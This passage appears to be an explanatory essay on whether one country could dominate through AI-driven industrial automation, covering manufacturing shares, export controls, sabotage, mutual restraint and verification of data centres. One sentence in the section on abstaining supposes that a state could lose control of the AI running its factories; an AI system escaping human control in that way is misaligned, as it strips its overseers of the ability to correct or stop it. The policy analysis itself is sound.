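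A lead in AI might not become a lead in automation, since Chinese factories install nine times as many industrial robots as American ones and Chinese companies make nearly all humanoids. Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether authoritarian states could lose the race to advanced AI but win the race to automate industry, and whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. The United States has about a sixth of world manufacturing, so its output would have to double 2.3 times to match that of all other countries combined, if theirs stayed constant. China has nearly three-tenths and would need 1.3 doublings.

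Countries behind the leader would probably try to catch up. They could copy the leader's designs, hire its engineers or buy its robots, and they could avoid repeating its failed experiments. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the American monopoly did not give Washington control over Moscow in the meantime. A lead also disappears if growth reaches a ceiling, such as a shortage of energy, because a country two years behind reaches the same ceiling two years later.

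Export controls can slow imitation, but they invite retaliation. If output doubles every 12 months, for example, delaying a rival by six months raises the leader's output relative to the rival's by a factor of 1.4. But if the rival responds by withholding magnets and gearboxes, and the leader's doubling time rises to 15 months, the leader's output after five years is half what it would otherwise have been, which outweighs the gain from the delay.

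Sabotage would have to be severe or well aimed to matter for long. An economy that doubles every year can recover in one year from losing half its factories, and in a little over three years from losing nine-tenths. Destroying the few plants that make irreplaceable equipment, such as chipmaking machines, would do more damage. An attack would also be more effective early on, before the automated sector had grown. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that this prospect could prompt rivals to threaten or attack it first. They also note that the spread of technology could preserve the balance of power.

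### Whether a country could abstain

Binder argues that no country could safely give up automated industry by itself. If the United States gave it up and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both abstained, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the machines. He concludes that someone would give in, because the temptation would never disappear.

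The argument is convincing for a country that abstains permanently, whatever the others do. It is weaker for a country that waits only as long as the others wait, because it can start as soon as someone breaks the agreement. The argument also assumes that automation is safe for the country that adopts it. If going first carried a serious risk of losing control of the AI running the factories, a state might be better off going second.

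Mutual restraint works only if each side can detect cheating quickly compared with the time an automated economy takes to double, though inspections don't have to be perfect. Suppose two equal automated economies, each able to double yearly, agree to stop growing, and one secretly continues. If inspectors find out after three months and the other side resumes growth immediately, the cheater keeps a 19 per cent lead. If they find out after two years, the cheater has four times the other side's output.

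Industry is fairly easy to monitor because new steelworks, mines and power stations show up on satellite images. AI research is harder to monitor because a data centre that trains a forbidden model can look the same from outside as one that serves customers. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, want governments to prepare verification tools before they need them. They also suggest closer oversight of data centres and ways to pause particular research workloads. An agreement would be easier to enforce because few companies make advanced chips, and a third country that wanted to break it would have to buy from them or spend years replacing them.
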